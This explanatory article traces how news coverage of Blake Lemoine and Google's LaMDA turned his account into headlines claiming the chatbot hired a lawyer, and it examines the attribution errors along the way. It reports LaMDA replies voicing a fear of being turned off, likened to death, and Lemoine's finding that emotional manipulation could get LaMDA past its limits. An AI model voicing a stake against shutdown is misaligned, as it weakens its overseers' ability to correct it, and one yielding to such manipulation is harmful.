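# The story that Google's LaMDA chatbot hired a lawyer

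## LaMDA, Blake Lemoine and the first reports of a lawyer

The story that Google's chatbot LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) hired a lawyer dates from June 2022. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had come to believe that LaMDA was sentient, meaning able to feel. Google placed him on paid leave early that month. *The Washington Post* then published an article about him which mentioned, in half a sentence, that he had invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA. Other outlets soon wrote that he had tried to hire a lawyer, or had hired one. Lemoine disputed this. *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022) reported on June 23 that, by his account, he only made introductions and LaMDA did the hiring. Google dismissed him in July.

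### How LaMDA produced a reply

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, introduced LaMDA at the company's developer conference in 2021. According to MobileSyrup (2022), Pichai said at the time that Google planned to build it into products such as Search and Google Assistant. LaMDA was a family of language models. The paper *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes models ranging from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

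Google first trained these models to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a collection of 1.56 trillion words. The collection held almost 3 billion web documents and 1.12 billion dialogues, over 90% of it in English. A model trained this way continues any text it is given in the style of its training data. Thoppilan and colleagues noted that a large language model given the opening of a news article will continue it with confident statements in a brisk journalistic style that have no connection to any reliable source.

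A second round of training, called fine-tuning, adapted the model for conversation. Crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, and other crowdworkers judged whether each reply made sense, was specific to the conversation and was interesting. A reply counted as interesting if it was likely to "catch someone's attention" or "arouse their curiosity", or if it was unexpected, witty or insightful. Google collected another 8,000 conversations to rate replies for safety. LaMDA learned from these ratings to predict how a human rater would judge a reply, including one it had generated itself.

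The finished system used those predictions every time a user typed a message. LaMDA generated several candidate replies. It estimated how safe each one was and discarded any that fell below a threshold. It then ranked the survivors by a score:

score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Each P is the model's estimate of the probability that a rater would answer yes. The candidate with the highest score went to the user. In an invented example, a bland reply with estimates of 0.95, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 3.15, and a vivid one with 0.85, 0.8 and 0.7 scores 4.05. The user sees the vivid reply, even though it is slightly less likely to make sense.

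That formula does not include factual accuracy, which Google handled in a separate step. Before answering, LaMDA could send a query to a search system, a calculator or a translator. The first word of the model's output determined whether the text went to these tools or to the user, the only two destinations in the published design. In one example, a draft reply included the claim that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró. Miró had been active since 1918, about half a century before Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions. LaMDA ran two searches, which turned up nothing to support the claim, and the final reply instead mentioned Gascoigne's background in Japanese flower arrangement.

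Thoppilan and colleagues told the crowdworkers to leave out of this checking any claims that the model made on behalf of "an improvised persona", such as "I baked three cakes last week". LaMDA's statements about its own fears or wishes look like the same kind of claim, so the fact-checking step would probably have let them through as well. The researchers also found that placing a few turns of sample dialogue before a conversation was enough to make LaMDA adopt a role fairly well.

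The paper dates from January 2022, and Google announced a second version of LaMDA that May. The chatbot Lemoine used may therefore have differed in some details from the published design.

### What Lemoine tested and what he concluded

Lemoine worked in Google's Responsible AI organisation. In the fall of 2021 he began talking to LaMDA as part of his job, to find out whether it produced discriminatory language or hate speech. For instance, he asked it questions meant to reveal bias against particular religions. Lemoine, who calls himself a Christian mystic priest, told NPR, in Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient' thinks a chatbot*, that he held further conversations on religion "just for my own personal edification", and that "one day it told me it had a soul".

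Slashdot's *The Google Engineer Who Thinks the Company's AI Has Come to Life* quotes passages from the *Post*'s account of what followed. Lemoine noticed that LaMDA's replies touched on its rights and personhood, and he decided to press further. When he asked what it was afraid of, the reply described "a very deep fear of being turned off". He asked whether that would be something like death, and LaMDA answered that it would be "exactly like death for me". Lemoine had introduced the comparison with death, so his question was a leading prompt, a message that suggests the answer it then gets.

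In April 2022 Lemoine shared a document titled "Is LaMDA Sentient?" with Google executives that included a transcript of conversations. Axios' *Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims* (2022) quotes a post in which he wrote that for six months LaMDA had been "incredibly consistent" about what it wanted and what it believed its rights were. He wrote that it wanted, among other things, Google to acknowledge it as an employee rather than as property. Someone who believes that a program has rights its owner is ignoring has a reason to look for a lawyer.

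Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, and Jen Gennai, the head of Responsible Innovation, looked into the claim and dismissed it. Brian Gabriel, a company spokesperson, said that a team including ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns and told him there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient, "and lots of evidence against it". He added that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that Google knew of nobody else who had drawn such sweeping conclusions. According to Google, such systems imitate the exchanges found in millions of sentences and "can riff on any fantastical topic".

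Agüera y Arcas had himself argued in *The Economist* that same week that neural networks were moving toward consciousness, and had written of his own conversations with LaMDA that "I felt the ground shift under my feet". Kahn (2022) reported in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’* that almost all the researchers outside Google who responded publicly disagreed with Lemoine. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the claim "nonsense on stilts".

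### The leave and the reason for it

Google placed Lemoine on leave on Monday, June 6, 2022. He announced it the same day in a Medium post titled "May be fired soon for doing AI ethics work". ABC7 News' *No, Google's AI is not sentient* quotes his explanation that the leave was connected to "an investigation of AI ethics concerns I was raising within the company". The *Post* published Nitasha Tiku's story on Saturday, June 11.

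Google said it suspended Lemoine for breaching confidentiality, according to the *Post* and Bloomberg Law's *Google Suspends AI Engineer Who Made Sentient Bot Claims* (2022). The Bloomberg report attributed this reason to Lemoine's Medium post and specified that the breach was sharing confidential information about the project with third parties.

Several outlets got the order of events wrong, which gave many readers a different idea of why Google put Lemoine on leave. Prater (2022), in *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient*, wrote that the leave came after Lemoine published transcripts of his conversations with LaMDA. Live Science's *Google AI 'is sentient,' software engineer claims before being suspended* made the same link and misdated the suspension to June 13. Silicon Republic's *Google sidelines engineer who claims AI chatbot is sentient* (2022)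 reported that Google had said publishing the conversations online was itself the breach. Publication cannot have been the reason for the leave, because Lemoine posted the transcript on June 11, when he had already been on leave for five days.

So the breach must have been something he did earlier. Lemoine published a list of people he had consulted to help "guide" his investigations, and it included US government employees. A lawyer would also count as a third party, and anyone asking a lawyer to represent LaMDA would presumably have had to describe it. Contacting a lawyer could therefore have been part of what Google objected to. But Google's quoted statements in the early coverage are about sentience, and none mentions a lawyer.

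### From inviting to hiring

The first report of the lawyer was in the *Post* story about Lemoine's leave. The *Post* wrote that Google's decision came after "aggressive moves" by Lemoine. It gave two examples: "inviting a lawyer to represent LaMDA", and a conversation with someone from the House Judiciary Committee about conduct at Google that he thought was unethical. The *Post*'s sentence places the decision after these moves without attributing it to them. It also leaves open whether the lawyer accepted the invitation, and it gives no source for the information, which could have come from Lemoine, Google or somebody else.

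By Monday, June 13, at least three versions were circulating. MobileSyrup stayed closest to the original, writing that Lemoine "reportedly invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA". It kept this separate from the sentence on confidentiality, and the word "reportedly" showed that the information was second-hand.

Silicon Republic credited the *Post* and kept its phrase "aggressive moves", but changed the verb, writing that Lemoine was "seeking to hire an attorney". A person can invite a lawyer to take an interest in a case, or just to talk, without planning to hire them. Seeking to hire means pursuing an agreement for the lawyer to act, usually for a fee. The *Post* sentence is consistent with an attempt to hire but does not report one.

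In *Fortune* that day, Kahn wrote that Google said it had put Lemoine on leave because he had leaked confidential information and behaved provocatively, for instance by "trying to hire a lawyer" for LaMDA. The *Post* had mentioned those actions alongside the leave in its own voice, whereas Kahn presented them as Google's stated reasons for it. He may have had a statement from the company that other reporters lacked, but he quotes none, and he gives the same list as the *Post*, a lawyer and then the House Judiciary Committee. It seems more likely that he paraphrased the *Post*'s account and made it more definite in the process.

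Undated early reports vary in the same way. Trusted Reviews' *Google suspends engineer who says AI chatbot has become sentient* was cautious, saying that Lemoine had "sought out potential legal representation" and separately giving confidentiality as the reason for his leave. Information Age's *Google suspends engineer who says chatbot is sentient* said he was on leave "after he sought out a lawyer". The International Business Times wrote that he "reportedly even hired a lawyer to represent the AI", which turns the attempt into a completed act, qualified only by "reportedly". That article borrows a phrase from the Axios piece of June 13 and refers to a post by Lemoine "from Saturday", so it probably appeared within days of the *Post* story.

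*LaMDA Comes Alive?*, an item in the AI newsletter The Batch, states without hedging that Google placed Lemoine on leave "for violating confidentiality by hiring a lawyer to defend LaMDA's right to exist" and by speaking to a member of the House Judiciary Committee. The *Post* had not said that the lawyer was hired, that the hiring itself breached confidentiality, or that the lawyer was to defend LaMDA's right to exist. The newsletter cites the *Post* for Google's denial that LaMDA was sentient, but names no source for these three claims.

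Nothing suggests that anyone embellished the story on purpose, and the detail printed next to the lawyer changed between articles in much the same way. The *Post*'s "representative of the House Judiciary committee" could be a member of staff, but Kahn wrote of "members" of the committee, and Information Age of a member of Congress. Lemoine told the *Post* that if he hadn't known what LaMDA was, he would have thought it was "a 7-year-old, 8-year-old kid" who happened to know physics. Prater's article changed even this direct quotation slightly, giving the second age as nine. Reporters commonly make such errors when they rewrite one another's work quickly. The lawyer was a minor detail in most of these articles, and Axios and NPR left it out.

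In all of these rewritten versions, Lemoine invites, seeks or hires the lawyer, and LaMDA is the party he wants the lawyer to represent. None of these outlets reported that LaMDA had asked for a lawyer or had itself retained one as its counsel. TweakTown's *Google engineer* came closest, with a headline in which Lemoine "tells the AI to lawyer up". The line beneath it suggested that LaMDA "could be the first lawyered-up AI". Lemoine still gives the advice here, but the chatbot is supposed to get the lawyer. The article itself does not mention a lawyer.

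## What Lemoine told Wired and what the headlines made of it

Reports that LaMDA itself had hired a lawyer began after June 17, 2022, when *Wired* published Steven Levy's interview with Lemoine, titled "Blake Lemoine Says Google's LaMDA AI Faces 'Bigotry'" (Mind Matters, *Engineer*, 2022). Lemoine told Levy that refusing to see LaMDA as a person was "hydrocarbon bigotry", a new form of an old prejudice. He also rejected a report about the lawyer and gave his own version, which other outlets then quoted, shortened and rewrote.

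### The account, claim by claim

Lodewick and Futurism, a science and technology news site, both quoted this part of the interview. Taken together, their articles contain seven claims:

1. LaMDA asked Lemoine to get an attorney for it.
2. Lemoine invited an attorney to his house so that LaMDA could talk to one.
3. The attorney had a conversation with LaMDA.
4. LaMDA "chose to retain his services".
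5. Lemoine was "just the catalyst for that".
6. The attorney then "started filing things on LaMDA's behalf".
7. Google responded with a cease and desist letter, a written demand to stop some conduct.

Lemoine was the only source these outlets cited, but he was better placed to know some parts of the story than others. He would have known first-hand whether a lawyer came to his house. The *Post*'s earlier mention of an invitation supports his account of the visit only weakly, because the *Post* may have heard of it from Lemoine.

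If LaMDA "asked" for a lawyer and "chose" to retain one, it did so in text, and a transcript would show those messages and what someone had typed just before them. Neither Lodewick nor Futurism quotes such an exchange. Retaining a lawyer means hiring one as one's own counsel, so Lemoine was describing LaMDA as a client, whether or not a chatbot can legally be one.

Lemoine described his role as "just the catalyst", which seems too modest. By his own account he passed on the request, invited the lawyer and hosted the meeting. He presumably also provided access to LaMDA.

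Lemoine mentioned filings, but he is not quoted as saying what the attorney filed or where. A lawyer can file a lawsuit with a court or a complaint with a government agency, and a non-lawyer might use "file" to mean sending a formal letter.

Lodewick reported that Google told *Wired* it had sent no cease and desist letter, and that the company did not respond when *Fortune* asked for comment. TechSpot (2022) also reported the denial. Google was better placed than Lemoine to know, since it would have sent the letter. Lemoine probably got his information from the attorney, who he said represented LaMDA, not him. But Google had a motive to deny putting pressure on a lawyer, and without the letter the two accounts remain in conflict. The denial also covers only the letter and leaves open whether a lawyer visited, talked to LaMDA or filed anything.

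In *Google's Controversial AI Bot Story Keeps Getting More Wild*, Sarwar made the letter into something more serious, writing that Google had allegedly got a cease and desist "order" issued against the attorney. Anyone can send a cease and desist letter, but an order comes from a court or government agency, and ignoring it can bring penalties. Sarwar also included Google's denial and Lemoine's complaint that the company had acted to "deny LaMDA its rights to an attorney".

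### What Lemoine was correcting

Lemoine began his account with "That is factually incorrect", and outlets disagree about what he was denying. According to Lodewick, an earlier *Wired* piece had claimed that he hired an attorney for LaMDA. Mind Matters wrote that *Wired* had reported he "found" one. TechSpot presented the denial as a reply to the accusation that he had made "aggressive" moves, including hiring an attorney. The *Post*'s sentence was similar but used "inviting" instead of "hiring". La Voce di New York (2022), an Italian-language news site, reported that he denied having advised LaMDA to get a lawyer.

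Lemoine was almost certainly not denying that he found a lawyer, because he went on to describe inviting one to his house. Lodewick's version fits Lemoine's answer best, because the answer is mostly about who retained the attorney and Lodewick traces the disputed statement to a particular publication. The version in La Voce di New York may come from headlines like TweakTown's, in which Lemoine "tells the AI to lawyer up".

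Lemoine may have been denying that he hired a lawyer for LaMDA, or that he advised it to get one. The first denial would be about who made the agreement with the lawyer, and the second about whose idea it was. The second matters more as evidence about LaMDA, because a chatbot that produces a request for a lawyer after its user has recommended one is following a leading prompt. Lemoine's quoted words, "LaMDA asked me to get an attorney for it", imply that the idea came from LaMDA, but they don't include what he had said to it beforehand.

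### From "claims" to fact

After Lemoine gave this account, outlets that named LaMDA as the hirer were following his words. On June 13, Fortune (2022) described him as "trying to hire a lawyer" for the chatbot. Ten days later, Lodewick's headline in the same magazine ended with "the bot hired the lawyer". The second version is strange, but it represents Lemoine's position more accurately.

Some writers still gave Lemoine the larger role in the hiring. Waite (2022), in *Blake Lemoine on the ethical implications of Google’s ‘sentient’ AI*, wrote on June 30 that LaMDA had asked Lemoine "to hire it an attorney". Lemoine's own phrase, "get an attorney for it", could mean this on its own, but his next sentences, one of which Waite quotes, rule it out.

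Dropping the attribution, the words that identify whose claim it is, did more damage. Futurism's first headline kept the attribution. Christian's follow-up on the same site, *Google Engineer Says Lawyer Hired by “Sentient” AI Has Been “Scared Off”*, quotes that headline as "Google Insider Claims Company's 'Sentient' AI Has Hired an Attorney". The follow-up's own headline attributes only the scaring off to the engineer and presents the hiring as background.

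*Google's Allegedly Sentient Artificial Intelligence Has Hired An Attorney* (Brizuela) makes a similar shift, applying "allegedly" to the sentience but stating the hiring as fact. A reader could doubt that LaMDA had feelings yet accept that it had a lawyer, although both claims came from the same man. Esquire Middle East qualified the hiring instead, writing that the program "has supposedly just hired its own attorney", but it had already called LaMDA a "by-definition living program".

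Other headlines had no qualification. In motoring.co.za's *Sentient chatbot hires its own lawyer* (2022), technology strategist Louis Fourie writes that experts do not think LaMDA is sentient and that the story of the lawyer is Lemoine's claim. The headline calls the chatbot sentient and does not attribute the story to Lemoine. TechRadar's *Google's AI hires a lawyer, but it's me who needs a counselor* is a mocking column that is also far more sceptical than its headline, and it calls Lemoine "this tale's most unreliable narrator".

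*Google’s AI That They Claim Isn’t AI Hires Lawyer To Prove He’s Alive*, a post by Hoob on an entertainment blog, credits the British tabloid *The Sun* but never names Lemoine. It quotes the sentence "I was just the catalyst for that" without identifying the speaker.

KMWorld's *What ‘sentient’ AI teaches us* went furthest. The columnist wrote that Google put Lemoine on leave "after LaMDA engaged a lawyer Lemoine introduced it to", and added "True story!" That paragraph cites no evidence for the claim. Readers might take it as inside confirmation because the columnist had worked part-time for Google's Responsible AI group, but the columnist had never met Lemoine and disclaimed speaking for Google. The column also opens by crediting Lemoine with a remark that Agüera y Arcas wrote, about feeling the ground shift under his feet.

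A short headline could be lively and accurate. Holmes's *Has a robot really just hired a lawyer?*, on a legal news site, framed the story as a question, and the line beneath the headline ended with "claims AI engineer".

The table compares ten versions. The last column concerns only Google's denial of the cease and desist letter. Many of these articles report separately that Google denied LaMDA was sentient.

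| Outlet or writer | Date in 2022 | Wording about the hiring | Attribution | Google's denial of the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futurism, first story | Undated, after June 17 | AI "Has Hired an Attorney" (headline) | "Google Insider Claims" in the headline | No mention of the letter |
| Brizuela | Undated, apparently before June 21 | AI "Has Hired An Attorney" (headline) | Only in the text | No mention of the letter |
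| Esquire Middle East | Undated, apparently before June 21 | Program "has supposedly just hired its own attorney" (text) | "Supposedly", then a quotation from "a scientist" | No mention of the letter |
| Lodewick | June 23 | "the bot hired the lawyer" (headline) | Engineer "corrects the record" in the headline | Reported |
| TechSpot | June | "LaMDA has hired an attorney" (text) | "Lemoine claims" | Reported |
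| La Voce di New York | June 25 | LaMDA has hired a lawyer to defend itself from Google (headline, translated) | Only in the text | Omitted, with the letter presented as fact |
| motoring.co.za | June 29 | "Sentient chatbot hires its own lawyer" (headline) | Only in the text | No mention of the letter |
| TechRadar | Undated | "Google's AI hires a lawyer" (headline) | Only in the text | No mention of the letter |
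| Holmes | Undated | "Has a robot really just hired a lawyer?" (headline) | "claims AI engineer" beneath the headline | No mention of the letter |
| Hoob | Undated | AI "Hires Lawyer To Prove He's Alive" (headline) | Credits *The Sun*, does not name Lemoine | No mention of the letter |

Lodewick's headline is harder to classify than the table suggests. It makes clear that the engineer is speaking, but the word "correct" implies that his version is true. The article is more careful, attributing each step to Lemoine and reporting Google's denial.

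### How the denial dropped out

Most of the articles that omit the denial also omit the letter, and Futurism's first story probably explains several of these omissions. Its quotation from *Wired* ends with the attorney filing things, just before Lemoine describes Google's response. Anyone who knew the interview only from Futurism would not have known about the letter or the denial.

The wording of other articles suggests that their writers worked from Futurism, directly or indirectly. Futurism wrote that Lemoine's argument rested on the program's ability to "develop opinions, ideas and conversations over time". Brizuela used the same phrase, and Esquire Middle East and motoring.co.za used close variants.

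A minor detail about the lawyer's fee also changed as the story passed from outlet to outlet. Futurism wrote that it was unclear whether Lemoine was paying or the attorney had taken the case pro bono (without a fee). Brizuela's article described the second possibility as taking the case "on a lark, and not charging anything". Esquire Middle East wondered whether the lawyer was "just taking the case as a joke". Lawyers do pro bono work in earnest, so the new wording changed a question about payment into one about whether the lawyer was serious.

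Esquire Middle East also altered Lemoine's words inside quotation marks, changing "LaMDA chose to retain his services" to "the program chose". The meaning is the same, but a reader comparing the two versions could not tell which was exact. Fourie's column changed the timing. Lemoine had said that the attorney "started filing things", but Fourie wrote that the lawyer "will start procedures" to defend LaMDA's consciousness.

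La Voce di New York made a more serious omission when it left out the denial and reported only that Google sent the attorney a formal warning. Its readers could not tell that the two sides disagreed. It also described the lawyer's conversation with LaMDA as private, a word missing from Lemoine's answer as Lodewick and Futurism quote it. If "private" means that Lemoine was not present, he could not have seen LaMDA choose the lawyer and must have learned of it afterwards.

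### The added motive

Several outlets also gave a reason for the hiring, the best known being that LaMDA wanted to prove it was alive. Hoob, citing *The Sun*, reported that LaMDA had hired a lawyer and was "planning to sue the company to prove it's alive". In the passage Hoob then quotes from *The Sun*, the attorney files things on LaMDA's behalf, but there is no mention of a lawsuit against Google or of proving anything.

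Lemoine's remarks to *Wired* provide some material for such a story. Futurism reported that he expected the fight to reach the Supreme Court, and a case about LaMDA's rights could well depend on what kind of thing LaMDA is. But this was his prediction about a dispute, and it does not establish why LaMDA had asked for a lawyer. TechRadar came closer to giving a source, writing that Lemoine had told *Wired* the point was to prove LaMDA is "a person", but it quoted only those two words in support.

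In the fuller quotations, Lemoine said, "I think every person is entitled to representation," a passage that both Mind Matters and Lodewick quote. He distinguished a person from a human, which he called "a biological term". By this reasoning, LaMDA should have a lawyer because it was already a person, whereas the headlines said it needed a lawyer to prove that it was a person. The word "alive" is a further change, since Lemoine was arguing about personhood and had said that LaMDA was not human.

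Brizuela's article may show how the motive developed. After the prediction about the Supreme Court, Brizuela added, in what reads as the writer's own aside, that if the program "can prove it is alive, this might lead us into the robot takeover". Esquire Middle East, whose article follows Brizuela's closely, speculated at the same point that "maybe" LaMDA would try to prove that it deserved the same rights as humans. A headline writer could easily have turned such a guess into a stated purpose. But the articles are undated and their order is uncertain, so Brizuela may already have seen the motive elsewhere.

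Outlets also gave different reasons for the hiring. La Voce di New York wrote that the lawyer would fight Google, while Fourie wrote that the lawyer would defend LaMDA's consciousness. The Batch had earlier written of defending its right to exist. These versions would probably agree more closely if Lemoine had given a clear reason. Brizuela's subheading had LaMDA hiring a lawyer "to represent it for something", which was about as much as Lemoine's quoted account supported.

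The motive still shaped how readers understood the story. In *Absurdist comfort for turbulent times* (2022), a columnist for Pique Newsmagazine, a Canadian local paper, described thinking every day about the headline "'Sentient' Google AI hires lawyer to prove it's alive" since coming across it. The column quotes Lemoine's account accurately and includes Google's statement that there was no evidence of sentience. It then suggests that the question "may soon be for a judge to decide", but names no court or case.

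## Lemoine's later statements and the corrections that followed

Lemoine discussed the lawyer in at least three more interviews after the one with *Wired*, the last published in March 2023. He gave the same answer each time about who had hired the lawyer. His account of what the lawyer did and who pressured the lawyer changed within days, and he left it out of later versions of the story.

### The lawyer who was "scared off"

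In the week after the *Wired* interview, Christian asked Lemoine who the attorney was, hoping to interview him for Futurism. "He's not really doing interviews," Lemoine replied, adding that "they" had scared the attorney off the case "pretty early". Lemoine described him as "just a small time civil rights attorney" and said that when "major firms" started threatening him, he worried he would be disbarred and backed off. Lemoine said he had not talked to him "in a few weeks".

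Christian then asked whether the attorney still represented LaMDA. Lemoine said he couldn't answer "one way or the other" because he was not the client: "LaMDA is (was?)." He also declined to pass on contact details, saying he doubted that interviews were the attorney's main concern. Christian asked what was, and Lemoine answered, "A child held in bondage." He presumably meant LaMDA, which he had compared to a child of seven or eight.

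These answers are hard to reconcile. If the attorney backed off early, he was no longer acting, yet Lemoine would not say that the attorney had stopped, and his last answer described someone still preoccupied with the case. Perhaps the attorney had stopped work without formally ending the arrangement. Christian found Lemoine "a bit hazy on the facts" and noted that Lemoine had earlier put off questions because he was on his honeymoon.

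The remark about "a few weeks" puts their last conversation at around the start of June, well before *Wired* published its interview on June 17. The *Post* also listed the invitation to a lawyer among the moves that came before Lemoine's leave on June 6. So the attorney may already have backed off by the time headlines reported that an AI had hired him. Lemoine's answer to *Wired*, as other outlets quoted it, doesn't suggest this.

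Lemoine also changed his description of the pressure. He had told *Wired* that Google responded with a cease and desist letter, which Google denied sending. He later said the threats came from "major firms", none of which he named. If he meant law firms, one of them could have written on Google's behalf, and both accounts might describe the same event. Google's denial would then be true only in the narrow sense that its lawyers, rather than Google itself, sent the letter. But Lemoine did not say whom the firms represented. A firm also cannot disbar an opposing lawyer, though it can complain to the authorities that discipline lawyers, which might still worry someone with a small practice.

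### The dismissal and the July interviews

Google fired Lemoine on July 22, 2022. Kantrowitz (2022) reported in *Google Fires Blake Lemoine, Engineer Who Called Its AI Sentient* that Lemoine broke the news a few hours later while recording an episode of the Big Technology Podcast.

TechTarget's *Ex-Google engineer Blake Lemoine discusses sentient AI* quotes Google's statement on his dismissal. The company called his claims about LaMDA "wholly unfounded" and said he had chosen to "persistently violate clear employment and data security policies", including the need to safeguard product information. The quoted statement does not mention a lawyer, though "persistently" suggests that Google was referring to more than one act.

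Big Technology Podcast's *Meet The Ex-Google Engineer Who Called Its AI Sentient* (2022) is an 84-minute episode released on July 27. Its description presents it as a wide-ranging interview about LaMDA, which Lemoine calls a friend, and about Google's reaction to his belief. The description does not mention the lawyer, though an interview that long could easily have covered him.

In the TechTarget interview, published the week after the dismissal, the interviewer suggested that Lemoine had hired an attorney to represent LaMDA. "No. You are misrepresenting what actually happened," Lemoine replied. By his account, he brought an attorney home to talk to LaMDA, which then "retained his [pro bono] services". The square brackets show that an editor added "pro bono". Lemoine may have said something similar in a passage that TechTarget cut, since the site edited the interview for clarity and brevity.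 The insertion is the closest thing to an answer to Futurism's question in June about who was paying.

Lemoine came closer here to explaining why LaMDA would have needed a lawyer. Asked when an AI needs legal rights, he said that this would become an issue "at some indeterminate point in the future", and that it had come up with LaMDA only because Google was unwilling to ask for LaMDA's consent before continuing to experiment on it. Lemoine himself had spent 15 to 30 seconds before each experiment explaining its purpose and asking for consent, and LaMDA had agreed every time. On his account, the dispute was about whether Google should ask for consent, whereas headlines described a chatbot trying to prove it was alive.

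Lemoine also said that AI personhood and AI rights were "never my focus". This is a little surprising, since he had invited a civil rights attorney to his home, but it is consistent with his claim that LaMDA asked for a lawyer. An experiment he described in the same interview complicates that claim. He had tested whether emotional manipulation could get LaMDA to do things it was not supposed to do, and found that it could. If he was right, a user might also have led it to ask for a lawyer, perhaps without meaning to.

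### The 2023 interviews

Lemoine's last known statement about the lawyer is in Mind Matters News' *Blake Lemoine and the LaMDA Question* (2023), a podcast episode hosted by Robert J. Marks. Asked whether he had ever hired a lawyer to help LaMDA, Lemoine said, "I didn't, but Lambda did retain a lawyer" (the spelling is the transcript's). He explained that he had introduced it to a lawyer, who then talked with it. When Marks remarked on the introduction, Lemoine pointed out that LaMDA "doesn't have legs" and couldn't walk to the lawyer's office. Marks said he had imagined it finding a lawyer online and sending an email. Lemoine answered that it might have done so if Google had allowed it to send emails.

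Marks had introduced the subject by saying he believed LaMDA once asked Lemoine, "Should I hire a lawyer?" Lemoine did not correct him, although he told *Wired* that LaMDA asked him to get an attorney. In Marks's version, LaMDA was asking Lemoine for advice. But Marks was speaking from memory, so his wording is poor evidence of what LaMDA produced.

Mind Matters News' *Can AI Ever Be Sentient?*, released in 2024, repeats the same conversation, so it is not a new statement. But it includes an earlier part of the discussion, in which Lemoine said that people use "LaMDA" to mean both a system that generates chatbots and any particular chatbot the system creates. He warned that talking about both could get confusing, and he did not say which of them had retained the lawyer. If it was a single chatbot in a single conversation, another chatbot from the same system might have had no interest in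 a lawyer.

Two other interviews from 2023 do not mention the lawyer. In April, Futurism asked Lemoine about coexistence between humans and AI, and he suggested that the best comparison was with dogs, which people own but accept responsibilities towards. He was also leaning towards putting human-like AI "on the shelf" for about 30 years, partly because people had not yet settled enough questions about human rights. This position is more modest than his argument to *Wired* that LaMDA was a person entitled to representation.

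In Siddhartha Podcast's *AI Sentience*, recorded in December 2023, the host asked what LaMDA had wanted. Lemoine said it wanted Google to put humanity first, and wanted people to treat it nicely, take its wants into account, tell it whether it had done a good job, and ask for consent before experimenting on it. He did not mention a lawyer. Shortly before, he had raised the question of whether the law should consider LaMDA a separate person from Google, which would have been a natural time to say that it once had its own attorney. But neither interviewer asked about the lawyer, and Lemoine's omission does not amount to withdrawing the story.

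A web search found no statements by Lemoine about the lawyer from 2025 or 2026. That is weak evidence that he made none, because a search can easily miss a remark in an untranscribed podcast.

### What stayed the same and what changed

The table sets the four accounts of the lawyer side by side.

| Interview | Who retained the lawyer | What the lawyer did | Pressure on the lawyer | Whether he was still acting |
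|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wired*, June 17, 2022 | LaMDA | Talked to LaMDA, then "started filing things" | A cease and desist letter from Google | No sign that he had stopped |
| Christian, the following week | LaMDA, which "is (was?)" the client | Backed off "pretty early" | Threats from "major firms" | Lemoine could not say |
| TechTarget, late July 2022 | LaMDA | Talked to LaMDA | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
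| Mind Matters News, March 2023 | LaMDA | Talked to LaMDA | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Lemoine consistently denied hiring the lawyer and said that LaMDA had done so. His account of the introduction and the conversation also stayed much the same. This consistency makes it less likely that he was improvising, but it is not independent evidence, because every version came from him. People also tend to settle into a fixed way of telling a story, whether or not it is accurate.

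Lemoine did not mention the filings or the threats to TechTarget or Marks, though these are the parts of the story most likely to have left documents. Their questions were about who hired the lawyer, so he had little reason to bring up the rest. The *Wired* interview is the only source for his claims about the filings, and his later account to Christian makes those claims harder to interpret, because a lawyer who withdrew early may have filed very little.

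### The public evidence for the lawyer

None of these interviews, nor the news coverage that followed them, produced a document or a second witness. Specifically:

- **The lawyer's identity.** Lemoine gave no name, firm or location, only the description of a "small time civil rights attorney".
- **The filings.** He named no court or agency and gave no date or case number.
- **The letter or threats.** Nobody published a letter, and Lemoine did not name the "major firms".
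- **The meeting.** There is no published recording or transcript of the lawyer's conversation with LaMDA, and the lawyer has not publicly confirmed that it happened.

Some of this secrecy would be normal if the story were true. Lawyers must keep their clients' affairs confidential, and one who feared for his licence would have another reason to avoid reporters. Lemoine, already on leave over confidentiality, had a reason not to publish more of LaMDA's conversations, although he had released one long transcript in June. Confidentiality explains the missing filings less well, because court filings are usually public.

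Press reports mention no filings, but that does not prove there were none. Christian and TechTarget do not report having searched court records. Without the lawyer's name or a location, anyone trying to do so would have to guess which courts to check and under what name the case appeared. A thorough search could turn up a lawsuit, but it would miss a letter, a confidential complaint to an agency or a document that the lawyer drafted but never submitted, and Lemoine might have meant any of these.

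### Corrections and new mistakes

Lemoine's denial led to at least one formal correction. The Stanford Daily's *Is Google's AI sentient?*, published on August 2, 2022, originally stated that he had hired a lawyer for LaMDA. A reader, who later posted in the comments of the newsletter Big Technology, objected to the phrase "hired a lawyer for the AI chatbot" and pointed the newspaper to the TechTarget interview. The Daily then added a note regretting the error and saying that, according to that interview, Lemoine invited an attorney to his house and the chatbot retained the attorney's services.

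The note attributes this version to Lemoine, but the body of the article still reads "Lemoine revealed that LaMDa had hired an attorney", and gives the purpose as defending the chatbot's rights as a person. "Revealed" implies that the hiring was a fact, and the corrected article offers no evidence for it beyond his word. The statement also fits oddly with the article's quotation from John Etchemendy, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who calls LaMDA "a software program designed to produce sentences".

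The Daily also gets the chronology wrong. It places the revelation "less than a week" after Lemoine's leave began on June 6, but *Wired* published the interview 11 days after that date. The article also links the leave to Lemoine having given a US senator documents that allegedly showed religious discrimination by Google and its technology, not to the lawyer.

Articles that corrected one detail often left other errors in place. Lodewick explained in June that Lemoine denied hiring the attorney, but in the same article repeated the common mistake that Lemoine's leave came after he published his conversations with LaMDA. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… AI right*, an undated item that treats the *Wired* interview as new, describes Lemoine as "fired" in its first sentence and "suspended" in its second. It probably appeared soon after the interview, before he was fired.

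Wikipedia's article on LaMDA contained a similar mistake more than four years later. On December 5, 2026, it stated that Lemoine had revealed to *Wired* that "he had been dismissed by Google after he hired an attorney" at the chatbot's request. Lemoine was on paid leave when he gave that interview. Google fired him five weeks after it was published, on July 22, a date the Wikipedia article gives correctly in its next sentence. He also denied in the interview that he had hired the attorney, and only the claim that LaMDA requested one matches his quoted account.

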